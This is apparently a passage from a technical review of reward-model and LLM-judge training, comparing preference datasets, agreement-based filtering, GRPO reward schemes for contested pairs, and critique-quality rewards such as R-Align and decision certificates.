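Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models with six loss functions each, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many pairs and about the same agreement between annotators. Averaged over the 18 combinations, models trained on HelpSteer2 scored 77.9% on RewardBench, and those trained on HelpSteer3 scored 73.8%. On RM-Bench, both averaged about 61.5%. The study did not come from Nvidia, which made both datasets.

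Nvidia's own results are similar. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter scalar model on separate parts of HelpSteer3. Training on the 4,918 science and technology pairs alone gave 78.4% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. Training on all 40,476 pairs gave 78.5% and 68.9%.

Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the data they used for RM-R1 to output the labeled verdict directly, without reasoning. Using all the data rather than about 12% of it raised the model's average score over three benchmarks from 76.6% to 77.4%.

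None of these comparisons used a filter that targets contested pairs. Dropping an eighth of the data by topic keeps the same mix of easy and hard pairs within the remaining topics, but an agreement filter removes the hard pairs first. Each pair it drops could therefore hurt performance more, especially for a judge, which learns only from pairs on which its verdicts vary.

### The same scalar model on different datasets

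Wang and colleagues also trained their 70-billion-parameter scalar model on three older datasets.

| Training set | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |

HelpSteer2-Preference is by far the smallest of the three, with about 7,000 pairs after Nvidia's filtering, while the Skywork collection has about 80,000. Both larger sets are mixtures that include some HelpSteer2 data. At first sight, the small, strictly filtered dataset has outperformed two large, less carefully filtered ones.

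The difference has several other possible explanations. Nvidia made HelpSteer2-Preference and also ran the test, so its researchers had more experience in training on that dataset than on the others. Their loss function gives more weight to stronger preferences, which can only help with datasets that record preference strength, as HelpSteer2-Preference does. The datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and who labeled them, so even a fair test could not show that filtering caused the difference.

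Another problem with the Skywork collection is that the version Wang and colleagues used still contained the math and code pairs with the chat-formatting marker that Chen and colleagues removed for RM-R1. A scalar model can learn the marker instead of the quality of the answer. This probably doesn't fully explain the low score, because the Skywork model trailed the HelpSteer2-Preference model on RM-Bench by more in chat (7.3 points) than in math (4.8) or code (3.1).

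### Agreement between annotators is a poor guide

Ranking the parts of HelpSteer3 by how well Wang and colleagues' scalar models do on RM-Bench gives almost the opposite order from ranking them by kappa. If cleaner labels make better reward models, and high agreement means clean labels, the parts with the highest kappa should have given the best results.

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Pairs | Kappa | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
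|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |

The last three kappas are nearly identical, so the order means little, and JudgeBench gives a different one. The multilingual kappa is lower mainly because those annotators gave milder ratings. But selecting data for a high kappa would have excluded the part that did best on RM-Bench.

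Wang and colleagues compared a model trained on the three English parts with one trained on the multilingual part. They differed mainly in how much they favored style. When both responses were short, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%.

The English annotators therefore agreed slightly more, but the model learned a stronger preference for length from their labels. Filtering for agreement would not remove this preference, or other tastes that annotators share, and could even strengthen it.

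Whether the preference is a fault depends on what the reward model is for. Wang and colleagues used both models to train assistants, which they tested on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. An assistant trained with an older Nvidia reward model scored 80.7, even though that reward model scored just 70.7% on RM-Bench.

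The best reward model on RM-Bench thus produced the worst of the three assistants. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each assistant was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, and the language model that judges Arena Hard may be biased toward long answers. Still, a developer who selected training data by RM-Bench scores alone would have chosen poorly for this purpose.

### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

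Wang and colleagues also trained judges by reinforcement learning, starting from a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. These judges write a critique and then give scores, and the higher score decides the verdict. The table's pair counts include ties, which they left out of training.

| Training set | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 81.7% | 72.0% |
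| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| English parts of HelpSteer3 | 32,413 | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual part of HelpSteer3 | 8,063 | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Judges trained on the larger HelpSteer3 dataset scored slightly higher on both benchmarks than those trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. The 3.1-point gap on JudgeBench amounts to only 11 of the 350 pairs in this version. Both datasets passed nearly the same filter, so the comparison reflects differences in size and content more than in cleanliness.

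The judge trained on only the multilingual part, a fifth of the pairs, again had the best RM-Bench score. On JudgeBench, it scored 2.8 points below the judge trained on the full dataset. The smaller set therefore gave a better judge on one benchmark, but nobody had filtered it to be cleaner than the rest.

The choice of data seems to matter less for the judges than for the scalar models. Across the same four training sets, the scalar models' scores vary by 5.1 points on each benchmark, while the judges' vary by 2.5 points on RM-Bench and 3.1 on JudgeBench. The scalar model scored lower on both benchmarks when trained on the English and multilingual parts together than on the English parts alone. With the same change, the judge's score barely fell on RM-Bench and rose by 1.7 points on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges adapt better to the different parts.

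If that is right, a judge may gain less from filtering than the experiments on scalar models suggest. But the judges and scalar models started from different base models, and the judges' higher scores leave less room for variation.

None of these comparisons keeps the pool of pairs fixed and changes only the filter. A direct test would be to train the same judge on all the pairs, on the filtered pairs, and on a random subset as large as the filtered set, with the same number of updates each time. It would need several runs of each and a large test set, because if two equally good judges give different verdicts on 20% of JudgeBench pairs, their scores can differ by up to about 5 points by chance.

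### The pairs that RM-R1 removed

Chen and colleagues removed Magpie Ultra, about 30% of the Skywork collection, because the chat-formatting marker gave away the rejected response. The rejected responses also usually ran over several turns of conversation, while the accepted ones usually had only one. Wrong labels were not the reason for the removal, so it is not evidence about contested pairs.

Once a judge reliably detects the marker, GRPO gets no training signal from those pairs, which make up nearly a third of the data. The judge may also have learned to avoid the marker or long conversations in general.

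An agreement filter would not catch this problem. If the labels are right, careful annotators and most strong models will agree with them. A reward model trained on the collection would be especially confident about these pairs because the marker reveals the label, so a filter that keeps the pairs with the largest score gaps would tend to keep all of them. A simple check is to test how well a small classifier can predict the label from formatting alone.

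Removing Magpie Ultra seems sensible, but its effect on RM-R1 is unknown. In their ablations, Chen and colleagues compare prompts, training stages, model sizes and lengths of reasoning, but not versions of the dataset with and without Magpie Ultra. RM-R1's good scores therefore do not show that removing the 30% helped, or that removing a different 30% would.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The standard benchmarks can measure some of the benefits of filtering but few of its costs. RM-Bench pairs a good response written by GPT-4o with a version containing an inserted error, sometimes a single changed word. People verified that one version was correct and the other was not. JudgeBench also pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. According to Yeh and Li, mislabeled pairs were removed from RewardBench by hand.

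These are reasonable ways to make a test reliable, but they exclude most of the pairs that an agreement filter removes from training, such as the choice between a long and a short answer about necklaces. A judge could get much worse at predicting what people prefer in such pairs without its test score falling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge trained on filtered pairs is right on 86% of clear pairs and matches a new annotator on 55% of contested ones, while a judge trained on all the pairs gets 85% and 62%. The first judge would score a point higher on a benchmark of clear pairs. But if a quarter of the pairs in use are contested, about the share that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2, the second judge would match people slightly more often overall, 79% to 78%. None of the three benchmarks could be used to tell this case from one in which filtering does no harm.

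Something similar happens with real data when a benchmark and the annotators use different standards. For the code part of HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar model trained only on that part scored 54.8% on the coding pairs in JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. Filtering out style-based labels would probably raise this score, even though those labels follow the annotation guidelines.

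Liu and colleagues' result for raw Arena votes also suggests this. Those votes predicted other Arena votes best but did less well on the benchmark average. A test based mainly on correctness cannot distinguish careless votes from votes that reflect unusual tastes.

Keeping ties in the test set would help. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their models on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, including ties. Their model's predicted preference was within one level of the human one for 72.5% of pairs, compared with 48.7% for a model trained with a standard margin loss and given thresholds after training. On RewardBench, the corresponding models were only about 4 points apart, at 84.3% and 80.2%.

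Even this test leaves out the most contested pairs, because Nvidia used its spread test to remove them before dividing the data into training and test sets. To measure a filter's full effect on a judge, a developer would have to set aside a random sample of pairs before any filtering and collect several new votes on each. The developer would then need to report the judge's results separately for pairs on which annotators agree and pairs on which they disagree.

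## Keeping contested pairs and changing the reward

A developer can keep contested pairs in training and change the judge's reward for them. Rewarding each verdict in proportion to its votes has almost no effect under standard GRPO.

### Paying a verdict its share of the votes

Suppose five annotators compare two responses and three prefer A. A graded reward gives 0.6 for the verdict A and 0.4 for B. If all five prefer A, the rewards are 1 and 0, the same as the ordinary verdict reward. The judge learns as much from the split pair as from the unanimous one, although it ought to learn less. The table shows eight rollouts, six for A and two for B.

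| Votes | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each A | Advantage of each B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.55 | 0.087 | +0.58 | -1.73 |

The split vote shrinks both the gap between the two rewards and their standard deviation to a fifth, so the change of scale cancels, as it did for rewards of 1 and -1. With only two verdicts, any rule that rewards A more than B is equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for binary rewards. Training on a graded reward therefore has the same effect as training on the majority label, except when the vote is tied. In a tie, both verdicts receive 0.5 and the pair gives no signal.

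One way to restore the difference is to subtract the group's mean but not divide by its standard deviation. Each A then gets +0.25 on the unanimous pair and +0.05 on the split one. The judge also learns more slowly where its own rollouts nearly agree. A seven-to-one split among them produces an update 44% as large as an even split does, compared with 66% with the division.

Another way is to calculate the advantages as usual and then multiply them by a weight for the pair, such as the majority's share of the votes minus the minority's. The weight is 0.2 for a three-to-two vote, 0.6 for four to one and 1 for five to zero. An agreement filter does the same with only weights of 0 and 1. The multiplication has to come after the division by the rewards' standard deviation, because that division would cancel a weight applied to the rewards themselves.

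A developer can also keep GRPO unchanged and draw one of the five votes at random as the label each time the pair comes up in training. The average push on a three-to-two pair is then a fifth of the full push, by the net-push formula. The updates are noisier, but the judge can't memorize a fixed label.

Whether the vote share is a good weight depends on why the annotators disagreed. If two thirds of people prefer A, a weight of 0.33 is reasonable for a two-to-one vote. But if annotators each err 9% of the time, as in the earlier example, the same vote should have a weight of 0.82. A few votes also give a poor estimate of the share. Even if 80% of all annotators would prefer A, five of them will split three to two in its favor about 20% of the time. And if all five prefer a worse response because it is longer, the pair still gets full weight.

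Weighting also doesn't teach a judge to reproduce the split in votes. With the drift penalty and the earlier illustrative values, a judge trained on a three-to-two pair would end up picking the majority's choice 78% of the time, rather than 60%. That figure depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the votes.

Scalar reward models don't have this problem. If a developer uses the 60% share as a soft label in the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The vote changes the target score gap, and no later step removes this effect.

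Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), the Fudan group behind the reward-gap filter, used soft labels without collecting more votes. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, they passed the average score gap from their ten reward models through $\sigma$ and used the result as the label. The study-advice pair, with a gap of -5.86, gets a label of 0.003, which almost completely reverses the original preference. The running-routine pair gets 0.50. The same rule flips some labels, softens others and leaves the clear ones alone. Like the reward-gap filter, it would preserve any bias that runs through the dataset.

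### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can in principle adjust the reward to compensate. Cai and colleagues propose two such corrections for math problems graded by an unreliable checker, which accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$. Both corrections assume that $\rho_0 + \rho_1 < 1$ and that the two rates are the same for every problem and answer, so that errors depend only on whether the answer is right.

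The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde{r}$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$
\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}
$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, the reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and -0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker.

The forward correction needs only $\rho_1$. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and the update for a rejected one by $\rho_1 - 1$, here 0.2 and -0.8. The multiplier averages 0 for right answers and -0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training pushes only against wrong answers, which moves the model in the same direction as rewarding right ones.

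Standard GRPO cancels both corrections, just as it cancels graded rewards. Each correction gives one value to accepted answers and another to rejected ones, so normalizing rewards within a group restores the uncorrected advantages. Cai and colleagues point this out and use a fixed or slowly changing scale in place of the group's standard deviation.

Even without the cancellation, correcting with a single error rate helps a judge little. If a share $e$ of preference labels is wrong, both $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ equal $e$, and the backward correction multiplies the gap between the two rewards by $1/(1-2e)$ on every pair. With 20% of labels wrong, the factor is 1.67. A developer could get the same effect by weakening the drift penalty and raising the learning rate. The larger gap may recover some of the accuracy that a judge loses to noisy labels under the penalty, but it applies equally to right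 and wrong labels.

The forward correction could also remove a useful protection. If all eight rollouts give the right verdict but the label is wrong, ordinary GRPO makes no update. The forward correction does not subtract the group's mean by default, so it weights all eight rollouts by -0.8 and pushes against the right verdict. Correct labels on similar pairs should offset this on average, but the effect will recur each time training returns to the mislabeled pair.

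Cai and colleagues tested a checker whose errors broke their own assumption. It rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats but 45% in unusual ones, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six math benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the checker's uncorrected rewards. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The corrected runs also dropped the usual division by the standard deviation, so the corrections may not account for all of these large gains.

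Zhu and Kang found no consistent benefit from correcting for a known error rate. The wrong answers in their study were the model's own mistakes on particular questions, which a single rate cannot describe. Wang and colleagues tried traditional noise-correction methods on preference data and found them poorly suited to it because they typically ignore differences between examples.

Preference labels probably need a separate error rate for each kind of pair. In the earlier example, where the worse response is longer and 60% of the labels are wrong, the two rates add up to 1.2, which breaks the assumption that they total less than 1. The backward formula would give a reward of -2 for matching the label and 3 for contradicting it. In effect, it flips the label and increases the difference between the two rewards, which makes sense only if careful annotators have confirmed the 60% figure.

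### Letting the judge declare a tie

Adding a third verdict avoids the cancellation because sets of three rewards can differ in more than shift and scale. Suppose the judge may answer "tie" and always earns 0.7 for it, while A and B still earn their share of the votes. A tie then earns the most when the vote is three to two, and A earns the most when all five votes go to A. The table gives the GRPO advantages if four of eight rollouts choose A, two choose B and two declare a tie.

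| Votes | Each A | Each B | Each tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | +0.80 | -1.65 | +0.06 |
| 3 to 2 | +0.23 | -1.61 | +1.15 |

The fixed reward for declaring a tie can be too low or too high. At 0.5 or below, declaring a tie never beats siding with the majority. At 0.7, a judge that is right on only 65% of unanimous pairs gets more reward by calling them all ties, and it may stop distinguishing between the responses. The developer could start with a low reward for ties and raise it as the judge improves.

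A tie verdict also doesn't show whether a pair is a near-tie or annotators really disagree. Asking the judge to predict the vote distribution would be more informative. The judge could estimate that 60% of annotators would choose A, and receive a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between its estimate and the actual share. The best estimate would be 60% if annotators split three to two in favor of A, and 100% if they all chose A. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which estimate is best. The reward still depends on the quality of the votes, and three to five votes give only a rough target.

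### Ordered ratings and variance

A judge could also predict the human rating on a scale from -3 to 3 and receive a higher reward the closer its prediction is. But a reward based only on distance ignores which response the judge favors. If the human rating is 1, predictions of 3 and -1 are both two levels off, but only -1 favors the wrong response. The developer may want to add a penalty for getting the direction wrong.

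The best evidence on ordered ratings here comes from scalar models. On the held-out HelpSteer2 pairs described earlier, Afsharrad and colleagues' model predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time, compared with 10.9% to 16.1% for three standard reward models with thresholds fitted after training.

Given the shares of ties and slight preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, a model that always predicted a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues' model beats this baseline on both measures, while all three standard models do worse than the baseline. Adding thresholds to an existing reward model therefore seems a poor way to detect ties.

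Learning the strength of preferences helps less with choosing the better response. Afsharrad and colleagues tested 12 combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark, and their best method had the highest average in 7. They also report that when this method scored the wrong response above the right one on RewardBench, the average gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because their training penalizes large thresholds, which probably makes all the model's score gaps smaller.

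Fang and colleagues' approach tries to separate near-ties from real disagreement. Their scalar model gives each response a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that the first response wins is

$$
P(\text{first wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% vote fits a score gap of 1 with a combined spread of about 4. It fits a gap of 0.1 with a spread of about 0.4 equally well. Votes alone cannot fix the scale, so Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality clears a low bar and a high one. They prove that two such labels are enough to determine both the mean and the spread.

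They report better reward models and assistants on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The coarse labels come from another reward model or from a language model's ratings, so whether a split vote counts as close quality or wide disagreement depends partly on how that model rates the responses.

### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

All these rewards depend only on the verdict. With two choices, a judge can often pick the right response for a bad reason and be rewarded for it, even if every label is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tried to measure how often this happens. They compared judges' critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs with human-written ones, and counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match the human ones well enough. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came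 with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. They summarize the rate for leading models as 20% to 30%.

That estimate depends heavily on how a flaw is defined, since a critique may be sound but raise a different point from the annotator's. *R-Align*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, used a different reference and a different checking model, and found flawed reasoning behind only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate in that test, 6%, but it had also written the references and graded the answers.

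RM-NLHF, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, pays extra for a good critique:

$$
R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}
$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's main points match the human critique closely enough, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A good critique gets no reward if the verdict is wrong, because Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

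R-Align is stricter. It pays 1 only if the verdict matches the label and the reasoning matches a reference, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the rules under GRPO for eight rollouts. Four have the right verdict and a sound critique, two have the right verdict and a flawed critique, and two have the wrong verdict. (Lai and colleagues themselves used PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare rollouts within a group.)

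| Reward | Right verdict, sound critique | Right verdict, flawed critique | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.58 | +0.58 | -1.73 |
| RM-NLHF with $\lambda = 1$ | +0.90 | -0.30 | -1.51 |
| R-Align | +1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 |

Both rules also let the judge learn from easy pairs. If all eight verdicts are right but some critiques are flawed, the rules still reward the rollouts differently, while the verdict reward is the same for all eight and gives no signal. But the rules can do harm when the label is wrong and every rollout agrees with it, because the judge would then learn which arguments for the worse response best match the reference.

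Comparing critiques is itself error-prone. Wang and colleagues checked their method on 49 hand-labeled examples, and GPT-5 mini, the model they used in training, classified 86% of them correctly. When it had to judge whether each critique was correct without a human critique for comparison, its accuracy was only 49%. Human critiques therefore help a great deal, but few datasets have them. For datasets without them, Wang and colleagues train a scalar model to predict the reward from the judge's critique, and keep updating it as the judge changes.

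In their test on HelpSteer3, the critique reward gave consistently better results than the verdict reward from about step 70, with both a 7-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Whether better reasons give a better judge

R-Align gives the clearest comparison with the verdict reward. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge on HelpSteer3 and much of RM-R1's data, once with the verdict reward and once with R-Align's. They then used the judges to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant, which averaged 53.9% on eight benchmarks before this training.

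| Judge | Verdicts matching HelpSteer3 labels | Correct verdicts with flawed reasoning | Assistant's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1% |
| Verdict reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but worsened its reasoning, and it hardly improved the assistant. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the verdict reward lowered the assistant's score from 58.1% to 57.6%, while R-Align raised it to 59.7%. Flawed reasoning rose less consistently. For the smaller judge, the verdict reward slightly lowered the rate of flawed reasoning on HelpSteer3 but raised it on the other two test sets.

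Some of R-Align's improvement in reasoning comes from learning to imitate its references, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote them for both training and testing. The assistant's gain is better evidence because most of the benchmarks used to measure it do not depend on those references. Lai and colleagues also found that the assistant improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, although the two judges had nearly equal label accuracy. The Reward Reasoning Model gave flawed reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3.

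Across the judges tested, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the assistant's score. The share of judgments with both a correct verdict and sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. These figures come from only a handful of judges, though, and one collapsed run can strongly affect them. If label accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a judge is, a filter that raises accuracy by a point may not help much.

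### Decision certificates

Reference explanations are expensive, and a good reason may not match them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore score the judge's argument directly. They treat it as a decision certificate, an argument that should be enough to support the verdict, and score it from 0 to 1 on three properties:

- Soundness: the responses support the factual claims, and the conclusions follow from them.
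- Coverage: the argument addresses the important differences, which a language model lists without seeing the argument.
- Decision support: the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, even if every criterion the judge left open went the other way.

Soundness depends on the weakest claim under each criterion. In the sickle-cell example, the judge gave accuracy 40% of the weight and, under that criterion, made a doubtful claim about vision loss. If that claim scored 0.3 and every other criterion scored 1, soundness would be $0.3^{0.4}$, or about 0.62. Soundness would therefore penalize the judge for the claim even though its verdict was right, which the verdict reward cannot do.

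The overall quality $Q$ is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score pulls down the whole. Sun and colleagues combine it with the verdict as

$$
Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1 + \lambda}
$$

where $O$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. They use this score to choose examples for imitation and DPO, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. About 3,000 of their 8,000 DPO pairs compare a strong and a weak argument for the same correct verdict.

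The table compares judges trained on certificates with judges trained on verdicts alone, using the same source data. A JudgeBench pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both response orders.

| Base model | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, certificates | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

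The gains appear in all four comparisons, though on JudgeBench they are only 12 or 13 pairs each. Language models do the scoring, so their biases could affect which arguments count as sound. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a better explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

On contested pairs, the reference-based methods can be as one-sided as the labels. For datasets with labels only, Gemini 3 Pro is given the label before it writes R-Align's reference, so a wrong label produces an argument for the worse response. For HelpSteer3, it merges the annotators' different views into one explanation. A certificate score needs neither step. On these pairs, a developer could reward only the quality of the argument and not the verdict, so that a sound case for the long necklace answer would get as much reward as a sound case for the short one.

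Sun and colleagues' own rule doesn't go that far. It always ranks judgments that match the label higher than those that don't, and it discards any pair for which none of eight sampled judgments matches the label. Discarding those pairs is in effect another agreement filter.
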